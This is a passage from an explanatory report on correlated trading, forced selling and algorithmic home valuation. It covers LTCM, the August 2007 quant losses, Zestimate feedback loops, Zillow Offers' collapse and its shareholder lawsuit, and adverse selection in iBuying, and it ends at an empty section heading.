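Stock options give a similar result. The implied volatility of five-year options on the main American, British, French, Swiss and German indices, which LTCM had sold, rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points. It rose by 4.7 points for options on the Japanese Nikkei index, which LTCM had not sold. Across LTCM's thirteen major positions, price movements were consistent with the imitation account wherever MacKenzie had data. They were inconsistent with a simple rush to safety in five cases and possibly inconsistent in four more.

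The contrast in swap spreads is less sharp in proportional terms. The French spread rose by 35 percent, compared with 56 percent for the American one and 21 percent for the Japanese one. MacKenzie also had to use LTCM's portfolio as a stand-in for its imitators' holdings, which nobody had recorded, and the price data came from JWM Partners, LTCM's successor fund. The test also cannot separate sales by imitators from price falls caused by traders expecting LTCM itself to fail. It is good evidence that LTCM's kind of position did worse than comparable ones, but weaker evidence about who did the selling.

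MacKenzie also compares the crisis with September 2001, when the terrorist attacks again sent investors into safe assets. Such trades may have held only a tenth as much capital by then, and JWM Partners roughly broke even that month. But the fund also had less leverage than LTCM, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from having fewer imitators.

### When one sale forces another

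Leverage determines how much a trader has to sell after a loss. A fund with leverage of 25 to 1 has $4 of capital and $96 of debt for each $100 of assets. If prices fall by 1 percent, it has $99 of assets and $3 of capital, a ratio of 33 to 1. To return to 25 to 1 it can hold only $75 of assets, so it must sell $24 worth, or about 24 percent of its holdings. In general, with leverage L and a fall of f percent:

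required sale = (L − 1) × f percent of the original assets

Suppose selling 1 percent of the holdings lowers the price by k percent. The fund's sale causes a second fall of 24 × k percent. If k is above 1/24, or about 0.04, the second fall is larger than the first and a cascade begins. With leverage of 10 to 1, a cascade would begin only if k were above 0.11.

Imitation makes a cascade more likely even if no fund borrows more. Suppose k is 0.02 for a single fund, so the second fall is only 0.48 percent. Then suppose two other funds hold the same positions with the same leverage. One percent of the three funds' combined holdings is three times as many bonds, so k rises to 0.06 if the effect on prices is proportional, and the second fall is 1.44 percent. Each fund could miss this danger even if it had measured its own effect on prices correctly.

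In later rounds the funds have less left to sell, so the cascade slows unless prices become more sensitive to each sale. Prices did become more sensitive in 1998, as some dealers refused to trade or quoted absurd prices. New buyers can also end a cascade, but the buyers LTCM had counted on did not come in time. LTCM let its leverage rise instead of selling enough to bring it back down, so the calculation describes the pressure on its imitators better than it describes what LTCM did.

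### August 2007

A similar episode hit funds that use statistical models to pick stocks, balancing those they buy against others they sell short. Several of these funds had record losses in the week of August 6, 2007. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought American stocks that had done worse than average the day before and sold short an equal value of those that had done better.

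| Date | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Each ratio is the total value of the fund's positions, whether bought or sold short, divided by its capital. Khandani and Lo chose 8 to 1 because the strategy had become less profitable as more money flowed into such funds. Its average daily return fell from 0.57 percent in 1998 to 0.15 percent in 2006, so a fund needed nearly four times the leverage to earn as much.

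At 8 to 1 leverage, the losses total 27.4 percent over three days. A fund that kept its positions would have been down only 3.7 percent after the rebound, while one that closed them on the evening of August 9 would have lost the full 27.4 percent. Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund had sold a similar portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages, and that other funds then cut their own positions. The American stock market rose on August 7 and 8, so a general fall cannot explain the first losses. The quick recovery also suggests that forced sales had moved prices temporarily, since a lasting change in how stocks behave would not have reversed within days.

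This is an inference from prices, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative. They also contrast 2007 with August 1998, when they find that turmoil in bond markets had no discernible effect on the same strategy. Their daily figures are a little less clear, because the strategy lost 1.62 percent on August 31, 1998 and gained 6.59 percent the next day, but they show nothing in 1998 like the three-day run of losses in 2007.

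Khandani and Lo call the risk endogenous, meaning it came from the funds' own size and behavior. The possibility of a forced sale makes a crowded strategy riskier, but a volatility estimate based on past returns cannot include that risk if no such sale has occurred.

Managers can end up with similar positions without copying each other. Those who search the same price history tend to find the same patterns, and Khandani and Lo note that many also used the same few commercial risk models. AI models that many firms share could have a similar effect. *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (Raman, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes large pretrained models for reuse across many financial tasks, and repeats Lucas's warning that relationships learned under one policy may fail under another once people adapt. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure whether shared models make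 traders' positions more alike. Common news can also lead traders to the same positions, so a direct test would compare firms' holdings before and after they adopted the same model with the holdings of firms that did not adopt it.

### Home valuations that influence prices

The Zestimate can affect the sale prices it is meant to predict. Sellers consult it when they choose an asking price, and Zillow uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates. The Zestimate's effect on sale prices is difficult to measure because an attractive kitchen, for example, can raise both the estimate and the price. To measure it, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm. The estimates for most homes jumped without any sudden change in the homes or the market.

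In Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1 percent increase in the Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733 percent. After listing, a 1 percent increase in the Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.081 percent for a given asking price. Even if sellers got the full increase in the asking price, the two effects together would raise the sale price by only about 0.81 percent.

Fu and colleagues simulated how a disturbance spreads from one home to others. The disturbance faded because each effect was smaller than the change that caused it and because the algorithm averages over several comparable homes, whose errors partly cancel. They also checked this against the start of the pandemic, when prices were temporarily higher than expected in some zip codes and lower in others. The gaps between these areas disappeared within a few months.

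In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, Malik and Manzoor (2023) use a theoretical model to reach a more worrying conclusion, that people may come to trust the algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. They agree that an error in one home's estimate fades, and their model produces no price bubbles.

Take the home that would sell for $300,000 without an estimate, and suppose the algorithm puts it at $320,000. The 15 percent reliance in the earlier example is Malik and Manzoor's average estimate from Zillow data. The table shows what happens if reliance rises while the estimate stays equally wrong:

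| Reliance on the estimate | Sale price | Error that the algorithm's test records |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| 15% | $303,000 | $17,000 |
| 90% | $318,000 | $2,000 |
| 100% | $320,000 | $0 |

The algorithm appears more accurate only because people follow it. If Zillow then displays a narrower range around its estimates, sellers may rely on them even more, which reduces the recorded error again. At 100 percent reliance, ε equals 1 and every estimate is a stable point. New sales no longer move the estimate back toward $300,000, so prices can become erratic even though the recorded error is zero.

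The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because Fu and colleagues hold people's reliance on the algorithm at its measured level, while Malik and Manzoor let it grow with the algorithm's displayed confidence. Malik and Manzoor also assume that neither Zillow nor its users correct for the feedback. If users understood the feedback, the problem would be smaller but would not disappear. The studies also measure different things. Fu and colleagues measure how long a disturbance lasts, and Malik and Manzoor measure how far prices in general stray from what buyers would otherwise pay.

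The evidence for growing overconfidence is weak. When Zillow introduced its new algorithm in June 2021, the average width of the displayed range rose from 22.7 to 24.7 percent, although the average error fell from 4.36 to 3.41 percent. Malik and Manzoor suggest that the earlier ranges had been too narrow. But the new algorithm may have calculated the ranges differently, and if Zillow did correct an overconfident algorithm, that contradicts the model's assumption that it would not.

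Errors in individual estimates should fade at the level of reliance that both studies measured. The pandemic check is less reassuring about errors common to many homes, because it compares zip codes with one another and so could not detect an error that raised estimates by the same amount everywhere.

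## Zillow Offers, 2018 to 2021

An iBuyer loses the most money when its price estimates share the same error across many homes. Suppose a company buys 9,680 homes in one quarter, as Zillow did in the summer of 2021, and the errors in its resale estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percent. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percent, so an error on one house has little effect on the total. But if every estimate is also 5 percent too high, the company loses that 5 percent on its whole stock, however many homes it buys.

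### How Zillow built an offer

Most of the public detail about Zillow's pricing comes from the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the investor Jeremy Jaeger filed on behalf of Zillow's shareholders. It draws on Zillow's public statements, press reports and interviews with five unnamed former employees. Its claims about decisions inside the company are allegations that were never tested at trial.

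According to the complaint, an offer normally took four steps:

1. The Zestimate gave the home's current value.
2. Pricing analysts adjusted that value for the particular home.
3. Other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow offered the owner the resulting resale price.
4. If the owner was interested, a team inspected the home, and Zillow subtracted the expected cost of repairs to reach a final offer. The owner could then complete the sale in as little as 7 days or as many as 90.

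Like other iBuyers, Zillow expected to earn its money mainly from a fee similar to an agent's commission, and from related services such as mortgages. It aimed to keep its return on each home within 2 percent of zero, before interest. In the second quarter of 2021 it did much better than that. Figures that Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, gave investors imply the following for a home that Zillow resold for $400,000:

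| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of acquiring the home | $348,400 |
| Renovation, holding and selling costs | $28,600 |
| Return before interest | $23,000 |

The target range was $8,000 either side of zero, so a resale estimate that was off by a little over 2 percent could put a home outside it.

Because the first offer equaled the expected resale price, Zillow paid owners for price growth that had not happened yet. If monthly price growth is one percentage point lower than a model predicts, the model's estimate of today's value can still be right, but its forecast will be about 3 percent too high at three months and about 6 percent too high at six. Barton later said the business depended on accurate forecasts three to six months ahead.

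Zillow's public evidence of accuracy was a poor test of its forecasts of resale prices. In February 2021 Stan Humphries, the chief analytics officer, said that when owners turned down an offer and sold in the usual way, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1 percent. Many of these sales probably came sooner than a resale by Zillow would have, because Zillow had to complete the purchase, renovate and relist first. The comparison also left out every home that Zillow bought.

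### Purchases in 2020 and 2021

Zillow started buying homes in Phoenix and Las Vegas in 2018 and was buying in 22 markets by the end of 2019. Rich Barton, who returned as chief executive in February 2019, set a target of 5,000 homes a month and $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years. Zillow stopped buying when the pandemic began and resumed in May 2020.

The business needed volume to cover its overheads. In the first half of 2021, Zillow earned 5.5 to 5.8 percent on each home before interest, or about $83 million in total. But figures that Zillow Group (2021) published with the closure announcement imply that the segment containing Zillow Offers lost $118 million before taxes in those six months. The per-home figure therefore leaves out about $200 million in interest and other costs.

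Volume was also the weak point early in the year:

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes in stock at the end | Return before interest on homes sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | 1,789 | 1,531 | 6.7% |
| First quarter of 2021 | 1,856 | 1,422 | 5.5% |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 3,805 | 3,142 | 5.8% |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 9,680 | Over 9,700 | Zillow expected to lose 5–7% on its remaining stock |

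Returns were high and volume was low because house prices were rising faster than Zillow's models predicted, which made its offers too low. Many owners refused them, and the homes Zillow did buy sold for more than it had forecast. Parker told investors in May that the company was still refining its models to catch up with accelerating prices. A former data scientist told the shareholders' lawyers that Zillow had concluded that it was "under-modeling" price growth, and that it was making too much on each home while gaining too little market share. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a senior vice president called the shortfall a "code red."

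Purchases doubled in the second quarter and more than doubled again in the third. Zillow got no warning from its returns, because they covered only homes it had already sold, many of which it had bought in early 2021, when it was pricing cautiously. On August 5 Barton said the company was back on track to buy 5,000 homes a month.

On October 18 Zillow announced that it would sign no new contracts for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog of renovations and a lack of operating capacity. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for about $2.8 billion. On November 2 Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers. The $304 million write-down covered homes that Zillow had bought in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for, and made up 72 percent of the segment's pre-tax loss of $422 million. Zillow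 Group expected to lose another $240–265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It bought 8,594 more homes in the fourth quarter under contracts it had signed before the pause.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | Who gives it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable prices | Zillow | Resale prices differed too much from forecasts |
| Overlays | The shareholders, citing press reports and former employees | Managers added to the prices that the algorithm and analysts had set |
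| Adverse selection | Economists who study markets with better-informed sellers | Owners accepted mainly the offers that were too high |
| Repair backlog | Zillow and the shareholders, who disagree about its cause | Homes stood empty, cost money and sold late |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a slowdown in price growth does more harm to a company that has just raised its offers, and a repair backlog gives prices more time to move away from the forecast.

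### The level of prices and their growth rate

Zillow's return per home went from a loss of 0.9 percent in the second quarter of 2020 to a gain of 6.7 percent by the end of that year, and then to an expected loss of 5–7 percent. This volatility fits Barton's explanation that prices were too hard to predict.

National house prices kept rising in the second half of 2021, though more slowly than in the spring. An iBuyer that pays the expected resale price can lose money from such a slowdown alone. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 today and is forecast to gain 1.5 percent a month for four months, reaching about $424,500. If prices grow by only 0.5 percent a month, the home sells for about $408,100. A company that paid the forecast price loses more than $16,000, even though the home's price rose by about $8,000.

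This is a location shift in the growth rate. Zillow had earlier faced the opposite problem, when growth sped up and its forecasts were too low. A model that reacts faster to recent sales corrects such an error sooner, but it also projects a temporary burst of growth further into the future. In June 2021, near the end of the boom's fastest phase, Zillow said its new Zestimate would "react more quickly to current market trends." That statement was about current values, and Zillow has not published the growth forecasts behind its offers, so outsiders cannot check whether those forecasts overshot in this way.

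The pattern of losses suggests an error common to many homes. The investment bank KeyBanc found that Zillow was listing 66 percent of its homes for less than it had paid, with an average discount of 4.5 percent. The share was 94 percent in San Diego and 93 percent in both Phoenix and neighboring Mesa. If Zillow had bought at fair prices and made only independent errors, gains and losses in each city would have been more evenly balanced. A local slowdown could produce this pattern, and so could an overlay, since the former data scientist recalled that its size varied by region.

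### Project Ketchup

The shareholders allege that in the spring of 2021 Zillow began a program called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with its larger rival Opendoor. Managers raised offers by automatically adding to the price that the algorithm and analysts had reached. The Wall Street Journal reported that one of these additions, the "gross pricing overlay," could be up to 7 percent.

Two former employees gave the shareholders' lawyers more detail. The data scientist believed that the first overlay came in late May or early June and added about 4 percent on average, and that the total reached 7–8 percent across all markets by July. The newspaper's figure was a maximum, so this average is a larger claim. A pricing analyst in the western United States remembered additions from March onward, made by a system called the Offer Calibration System. They started at around $10,000 and affected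 about a tenth of offers. By September they affected nine offers in ten, and the largest was $100,000. In one case the analyst valued a home at $800,000 and the system added $75,000, or 9.4 percent.

Zillow also allegedly raised its final offers, on top of the overlay, by deducting less for repairs. A renovation manager in the Southeast said that by June or July Zillow was often waiving some or all of the usual deduction.

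Purchases rose at about the time these changes began. But if the first large overlay came in late May, it can explain only part of the second-quarter rise, because sellers often took weeks to complete a sale. Parker gave the new Zestimate some of the credit for the quarter's record purchases, but Zillow launched that late in the quarter too, on June 15. The third quarter is much better evidence of the overlays' effect, because by then they had allegedly reached their full size.

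According to the shareholders, employees complained that the prices were too high. The pricing analyst reviewed homes that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days and always concluded that they would have sold at the original valuation. Zillow judged analysts partly on the accuracy of their valuations, so the analyst had a reason to blame the additions. But several employees in different jobs and regions described the same policy, and a renovation manager recalled senior staff openly discussing a strategy of paying more to gain market share.

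The purpose of the additions is less clear. The pricing analyst believed that they reflected the machine-learning team's view of where prices would be in 60 to 90 days, but could not give a specific basis for this. When analysts complained, that team replied that the system was working correctly. The data scientist instead said that the company, with more appetite for risk, added overlays on top of an unchanged algorithm. If the data scientist is right, managers knowingly paid more than the model recommended. But if the analyst is right, at least part of the overlay was a forecast, and its failure is also evidence for Zillow's claim that prices were too hard to predict.

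### Adverse selection and the repair backlog

An owner may know about a damp cellar or a noisy neighbor that no record mentions, and is more likely to accept an offer that overlooks it. The evidence that this adverse selection caused Zillow's losses is indirect. Zillow dealt with better-informed owners from the start, yet it earned 5.5 percent on each home in the first quarter of 2021. Adverse selection could explain the losses only if it became much worse that summer. This could have happened if offers based on fast price growth looked especially generous to owners who had noticed that homes nearby were selling more slowly.

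There is more direct evidence of a repair backlog. Zillow said shortages of labor and materials had made it worse. The shareholders allege that Zillow caused much of it by cutting what it paid for repairs by about 20 percent while buying far more homes. One contractor told Business Insider that Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting, while Redfin, another iBuyer, paid $2.25. In one southeastern market, the number of homes waiting for work reportedly rose from about 300 at any one time to 700 in June and 1,000 in September.

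Holding costs alone were too small to explain the losses. The shareholders' sources put the cost of holding an unsold home at between $100 and $300 a day, and their complaint uses an average of $208. At that rate, an extra month would cost about $6,200 a home, or roughly $60 million for the whole stock. The write-down was about $31,000 a home, equal to about 150 days of holding costs. When the third quarter ended, Zillow had held the homes it bought that quarter for at most 92 days. Zillow also took the write-down because it expected lower selling prices, not to cover past holding costs.

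The backlog could have done more damage by delaying sales. A three-month forecast is of little use if the home sells after six months, and the owner is exposed to any change in the market during the delay. Smaller renovations may also have made the resale forecasts too high. One renovation manager said that average spending on repairs fell from between $8,000 and $10,000 a home to about $4,500, and another Zillow employee said buyers had remarked that a house did not look like a Zillow home. If the models had learned resale prices from homes with fuller renovations, they would have overvalued homes that had less work done. Zillow would then have caused a concept shift itself, because homes with the same recorded facts would sell for less than before.

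### A rough check on the overlays

The $304 million write-down covered about 9,700 homes, an average of about $31,000 each. Zillow wanted an average of $400,000 each for the 7,000 homes it offered to investors, so the write-down was close to 8 percent of a typical home's price. Zillow expected to lose a similar amount, $29,000–32,000 each, on the roughly 8,200 homes it had under contract but had not yet bought.

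These figures almost match the average overlay of 7–8 percent that the data scientist remembered. Adding that much to each offer would cause a loss of about this size if the original offers were correct, but they had recently been too low. In the second quarter, costs came to $94.20 for every $100 of resale revenue, including $87.10 for the purchase. A 7.5 percent overlay on the purchase cost would have added $6.50 and turned the 5.8 percent return into a loss of only 0.8 percent.

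For Zillow to lose 6 percent, the middle of Barton's range, resale prices also had to be about 5 percent lower relative to the original offers than they had been in the spring. Slower price growth, adverse selection and cheaper renovations could all have contributed to this, and extra repair and holding costs would have had a similar effect. The four possible combinations are:

| | Without the overlay | With an overlay of 7.5% |
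|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter conditions continue | 5.8% profit | 0.8% loss |
| Resale prices about 5% lower | 0.9% profit | 6% loss |

On these assumptions, Zillow would have avoided nearly all of the loss if either the overlay or the change in conditions had been absent, because the spring profit was large enough to absorb either one alone but not both.

The calculation assumes that every purchase carried the average overlay, a figure that comes from one person's memory. It also assumes that Zillow did not raise its original offers in any other way. If Zillow had already corrected its models for the boom, as it told investors, the original offers left less profit to absorb a mistake, and the overlay corrected the same error a second time. The overlay could then explain most of the loss without any change in conditions. Deciding between these versions would require each home's original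 valuation, overlay and resale price, which Zillow has not published.

A slowdown in price growth alone is unlikely to have caused a write-down of this size. As long as prices keep rising, a home is worth at least as much at resale as it was at purchase, so a slowdown can cost the company at most the growth it paid for in advance. To lose 8 percent of the purchase price this way, Zillow would have had to forecast growth of at least 8.7 percent over the three to six months before resale, and prices would then have had to stop rising altogether. National prices kept rising, although prices in particular cities may have stopped.

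### Opendoor and Offerpad

Opendoor began buying homes in 2014 and Offerpad in 2015, and both were operating in the same national market as Zillow in 2021. Opendoor's lead in the first months of that year suggests that companies could still make offers that owners would accept during the boom. Contractors told Business Insider that Opendoor and Redfin often paid more than Zillow for the same repairs, and that some contractors had therefore put Zillow's jobs last or stopped working for it. A national labor shortage would have affected all of these companies, so it does not explain why some contractors turned away from Zillow.

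Opendoor and Offerpad kept buying homes after Zillow left the business. This is only weak evidence that they could forecast prices better, because buying and selling homes was their main business and they had more reason to continue. Zillow could rely on its websites and advertising, which earned $130 million before taxes in the quarter when Zillow Offers failed.

Events in 2022 give Barton's argument more support. Mortgage rates rose sharply, the housing market cooled, and both remaining iBuyers made large losses. This outside shift hurt companies that had no part in Project Ketchup, so even a company that follows its pricing model can buy thousands of homes shortly before the market turns. But the market changed much more in 2022 than in the slowdown of autumn 2021, so the later losses do not show that Zillow's were unavoidable.

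### The lawsuit

Zillow's shares fell 32 percent in two days in November 2021, and shareholders sued the same month. They argued that executives had misled them by attributing the surge in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand without mentioning the overlays, and by calling the savings on repairs durable. Zillow's lawyers denied securities fraud. The suit concerned whether executives had deceived investors, so even a verdict would not have established how much of the loss came from the overlays and how much from the market.

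The judge, Thomas Zilly, allowed most of the claims to go ahead. In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington let Jaeger represent everyone who had bought Zillow shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021, and had lost money because of the alleged deception. Its order summarizes the allegations about Project Ketchup but does not decide whether they are true. *Case Update* (2024), a notice from the shareholders' law firm, Hagens Berman, reports that Zillow appealed the decision to allow a class action and that the judge paused the case in November 2024 during the appeal.

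The appeals court upheld the class action. In July 2026 a judge set the trial for September 2027 (Law360, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*). Zillow's last way to stop the class action was an appeal to the US Supreme Court, which refused to hear it in early October 2026.

A little over three weeks later, on October 28, Zillow agreed to the $212.5 million settlement. Stempel reported that insurance would cover about $48 million of this. That leaves about $164.5 million for Zillow to pay. Part of the total will go to the shareholders' lawyers.

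When Hagens Berman (2026) announced the agreement, it had not yet asked the court for preliminary approval. Only after that approval can investors object or leave the class, and the court then makes a final decision. The court had apparently not approved the settlement by the end of November.

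## Adverse selection in algorithmic home buying

An iBuyer can overpay even if the housing market does not change and its valuation model is right on average across all the homes it values. The company buys only the homes whose owners accept its offers, and because of adverse selection, these are mainly homes the model has overvalued.

Suppose the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percent of a home's true value, and the company offers exactly what the model estimates. Owners know what their homes are worth. They also like a quick sale, so they accept anything above 3 percent below the true value. An owner therefore accepts if the model's error is above −3 percent, or −0.6 standard deviations:

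share who accept = Φ(0.6) = 73 percent

average error on their homes = 5 × φ(0.6) / Φ(0.6) = 5 × 0.333 / 0.726 = 2.3 percent

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The company overpays by 2.3 percent on average, or about $9,200 on a $400,000 home. Buying more homes does not reduce this average, because the owners who refuse are the ones whose homes the model underestimated most, and those underestimates would have canceled the overestimates.

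This result depends on what owners know. If they accepted or refused for reasons unrelated to the error, the average overpayment would be zero. It also depends on the model's accuracy. If its errors had a standard deviation of 2 percent, the overpayment would fall to 0.3 percent.

### Raising every offer

Now suppose the company adds 7 percent of the home's value to every offer, about as much as Zillow's alleged overlays. Owners refuse only if the model has underestimated their home by more than 10 percent, or two standard deviations. About 98 percent accept, and the average overpayment is 7.3 percent. The table also shows what happens if the company cuts its offers instead:

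| Change to every offer | Owners who accept | Average model error on homes bought | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.3% | 25% | 6.3% | 0% |
| −2.3% | 56% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| None | 73% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| +7% | 98% | 0.3% | 7.3% |

A higher offer increases both purchases and overpayment because it attracts new sellers and pays more to everyone who would have sold anyway. For every 100 owners of $400,000 homes, the 7 percent increase brings in 25 more sellers and raises the total overpayment from about $0.7 million to $2.8 million. About 93 percent of the extra money goes to the 73 owners who would have accepted the original offer.

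If the company subtracts the 2.3 percent overpayment from every offer, it still overpays. Some owners whose homes the model valued roughly correctly now refuse, so the average error on the homes it still buys rises. To stop overpaying, the company has to cut its offers by 6.3 percent, and then it buys from only a quarter of owners.

Purchases can also rise because the company's model has become more accurate. If the company halves the standard deviation of its errors to 2.5 percent, 88 percent of owners accept and the overpayment falls to 0.5 percent. Managers therefore cannot tell from volume alone whether their model has improved or their offers have become too generous.

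They cannot learn this by testing the model on past sales either. The test compares the model's estimates with prices that other people paid, and the average error would be zero both before and after the increase, because the extra 7 percent is not part of the model. Past sales also do not show which owners would have accepted the company's offer.

### What iBuyers bought from 2013 to 2018

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) is the main study of this problem. The July 2022 revision is the most detailed of its several versions. The study uses property and listing records from Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. These include about 6,000 purchases and 7,500 sales by Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin. Since the companies can't sell more homes than they buy, some purchases must be missing from the records.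 In Phoenix, these companies' share of home sales grew from about 1 percent in 2015 to 6 percent in 2018.

In that revision, iBuyers resold homes for about 5 percent more than they had paid, before repairs, financing and other costs. They paid 3.6 percent less than other buyers did for similar homes in the same zip code and quarter, and sold for 1.6 percent more than other sellers did. The discount cost the average owner about $9,000. iBuyers also charged owners fees similar to an agent's commission or somewhat higher.

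Such a discount is compatible with adverse selection if some owners will give up more than 3 percent for a quick sale. In the example, suppose owners accept any offer less than 10 percent below their home's true value. A company that cuts its offers by 5 percent then buys from 84 percent of them, at an average of 3.6 percent below value. Selection makes the average discount 1.4 percentage points smaller than the cut.

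The homes may instead have sold at a discount because they had flaws missing from the records. Buchak and colleagues think this is unlikely, because a flawed home should also resell for less, and iBuyers' listings seldom mentioned renovations. However, a listing may not mention a small repair.

The study's best evidence for adverse selection is which homes iBuyers avoided. A simple pricing model, fitted to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, predicted which kinds of home would be hard to price. From 2013 to 2018, iBuyers bought no homes from the quarter that was hardest to price, even in areas where they were active. They favored newer houses on modest lots, and among the homes they bought, they earned their lowest returns on those that were harder to price.

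iBuyers also avoided homes that were likely to sell slowly, although the owners of such homes might seem to need an iBuyer most. An empty house costs money every month, and a leak in it can go unnoticed. These costs force an iBuyer to offer less, which drives away more owners of homes in good condition.

### A model of speed and hidden flaws

To measure these effects, Buchak and colleagues built a model of a housing market in which people must sell one home before they buy another. An owner can list a home, which takes about 90 days to sell, or sell it to an iBuyer in 15 days. About 11 percent of homes have a hidden flaw. The owner knows about it, and an ordinary buyer finds it by inspecting the home. The iBuyer gets only a quick signal, good or bad, which is wrong with probability ξ. For each signal, it chooses the price p with the highest expected profit:

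expected profit = average of [chance that the owner accepts p × (resale value − p − repair cost)]

The average for a given signal covers both sound and flawed homes, with both patient and impatient owners. If the buyer offers less, it earns more on each purchase but buys fewer homes, and owners of sound homes are the most likely to refuse. The market keeps going because some impatient owners will accept a low price even for a sound home.

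The researchers chose 11 of the model's parameters to match data from 2018, including iBuyers' market share, their discount and how long homes took to sell. They then changed one feature at a time. The July 2022 revision gives these results:

| Change | iBuyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
| None | About 5% |
| iBuyers take 90 days to close a purchase | 0% |
| iBuyers take 10 days longer to close | Below 1% |
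| The signal is wrong a quarter of the time | Below 2% |
| The signal carries no information | Just above 1% |
| iBuyers can rent out homes while selling them | About 14% |
| Listed homes typically sell in 30 days | Close to 0% |

An iBuyer has to be fast and accurate. A careful inspection would reduce adverse selection, but the delay would drive away the impatient owners who are the iBuyer's main customers.

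The model gets the direction of iBuyers' effects right but seems to understate their size when tested on data that the researchers did not use to fit it. It predicts that house prices rise by 0.8 percent when iBuyers reach 4.88 percent of sales, or about 0.16 percent for each percentage point of market share. The July 2022 revision misplaces the decimal point and gives this ratio as 1.6, which is close to the 1.4 that the researchers estimated from actual sales. The model also predicts that iBuyers' arrival raises the chance of a sale within two weeks by 0.14 percent, compared with an estimate of 1.57 percent.

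### Valuation errors above 5 percent

A later version of the study, forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*, finds that an iBuyer's market share can collapse once its valuation errors are slightly larger than 5 percent of a home's value. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the researchers, describes this result in an article for Columbia Business School. The July 2022 revision instead measures accuracy as the probability of misjudging a home, so its results do not translate directly into this threshold. The 5 percent error is also unrelated to the 5 percent gap between purchase and resale prices, which Buchak and colleagues describe only as positive in the abstract of a later revision.

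The first example shows how a small increase in error could have such a large effect. Suppose the company cuts its offers just enough to stop overpaying, and owners still accept anything above 3 percent below the true value:

| Standard deviation of the model's errors | Required cut in offers | Owners who still accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.6% | 68% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 25% |
| 7% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.3% |

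Each cut to the company's offers drives away owners whose homes the model had not overestimated by much. This raises the average error on the homes that remain, so the company has to cut its offers again. The process soon stops if the errors are small, but if they are large it continues until hardly anyone sells.

The Zestimate's median error of 7.26 percent for homes off the market implies a standard deviation of about 10.8 percent if the errors are normally distributed, which is larger than the error in the last row of the table. Zillow's analysts and inspectors could reduce the error before the company made a final offer, but the figure shows how much error they had to correct.

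### When lower offers make things worse

When a few homes have large hidden flaws, a lower offer can raise the average overpayment, whereas in the example with normal errors it always reduces it. Suppose nine of ten homes are worth $400,000 and the tenth is worth $340,000, and only the owners can tell them apart. If the company offers the average value, $394,000, every owner accepts and the company breaks even. If it offers $384,000, the nine owners of sound homes refuse because the offer is more than 3 percent below what their homes are worth. The company buys only the flawed home and overpays by $44,000.

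Amit Seru, another of the researchers, describes the same problem in Kiger's *Flip Flop* (2021), saying that an average price pleases the owner of a "lemon" but insults the owner of a "peach". Owners can add to the problem by describing their homes inaccurately. *iBuyer vs Agent* (Zhang, Lu and Gui) points out that iBuyers have little time to inspect homes and so rely on what sellers tell them.

Opendoor's new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, blamed low offers for some of the company's recent trouble. On the *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he argued that the only owners who accept them are "people who know things that you don't know", and promised higher first offers and better inspections. *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025) reports that the company bought 1,169 homes that quarter, down from 3,504 a year earlier. Its profit after the direct costs of buying, holding and selling homes fell from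 3.8 to 2.2 percent of revenue. The share of its homes on the market for more than 120 days rose from 23 to 51 percent.

These figures fit Nejatian's explanation but are weak evidence for it. When a company buys fewer homes, earlier purchases make up more of its stock even if it chose them well. Nejatian had also just taken over and had a reason to criticize the previous strategy.

### Is adverse selection a distribution shift?

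Adverse selection causes a distribution shift if only the homes the company buys count as the cases on which it uses the model. Among homes with the same recorded features, owners of the less valuable ones are more likely to accept the company's offer, so p(y | x) differs between its purchases and past sales. This is a concept shift, so reweighting past sales by their recorded features cannot correct it. The shift is also performative, since the company's own offers determine which owners accept.

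Across all the homes the model values, the distribution has not shifted and the model's average error is still zero. The company's mistake is to treat the model's estimate as the expected value of a home *whose owner has accepted the offer*. It makes this mistake from its first purchase, so there is no structural break to find, and retraining the model on newer market sales would not fix the problem.

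Both descriptions are correct, but they differ on who or what is responsible for a loss. In a stable market, adverse selection still makes the company overpay, so the loss does not come from a change in the market. Managers could have avoided it by lowering their offers, inspecting homes more carefully or staying out of the business. If a change in the market makes adverse selection worse, that change is responsible for the additional loss.

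### How much this explains about Zillow

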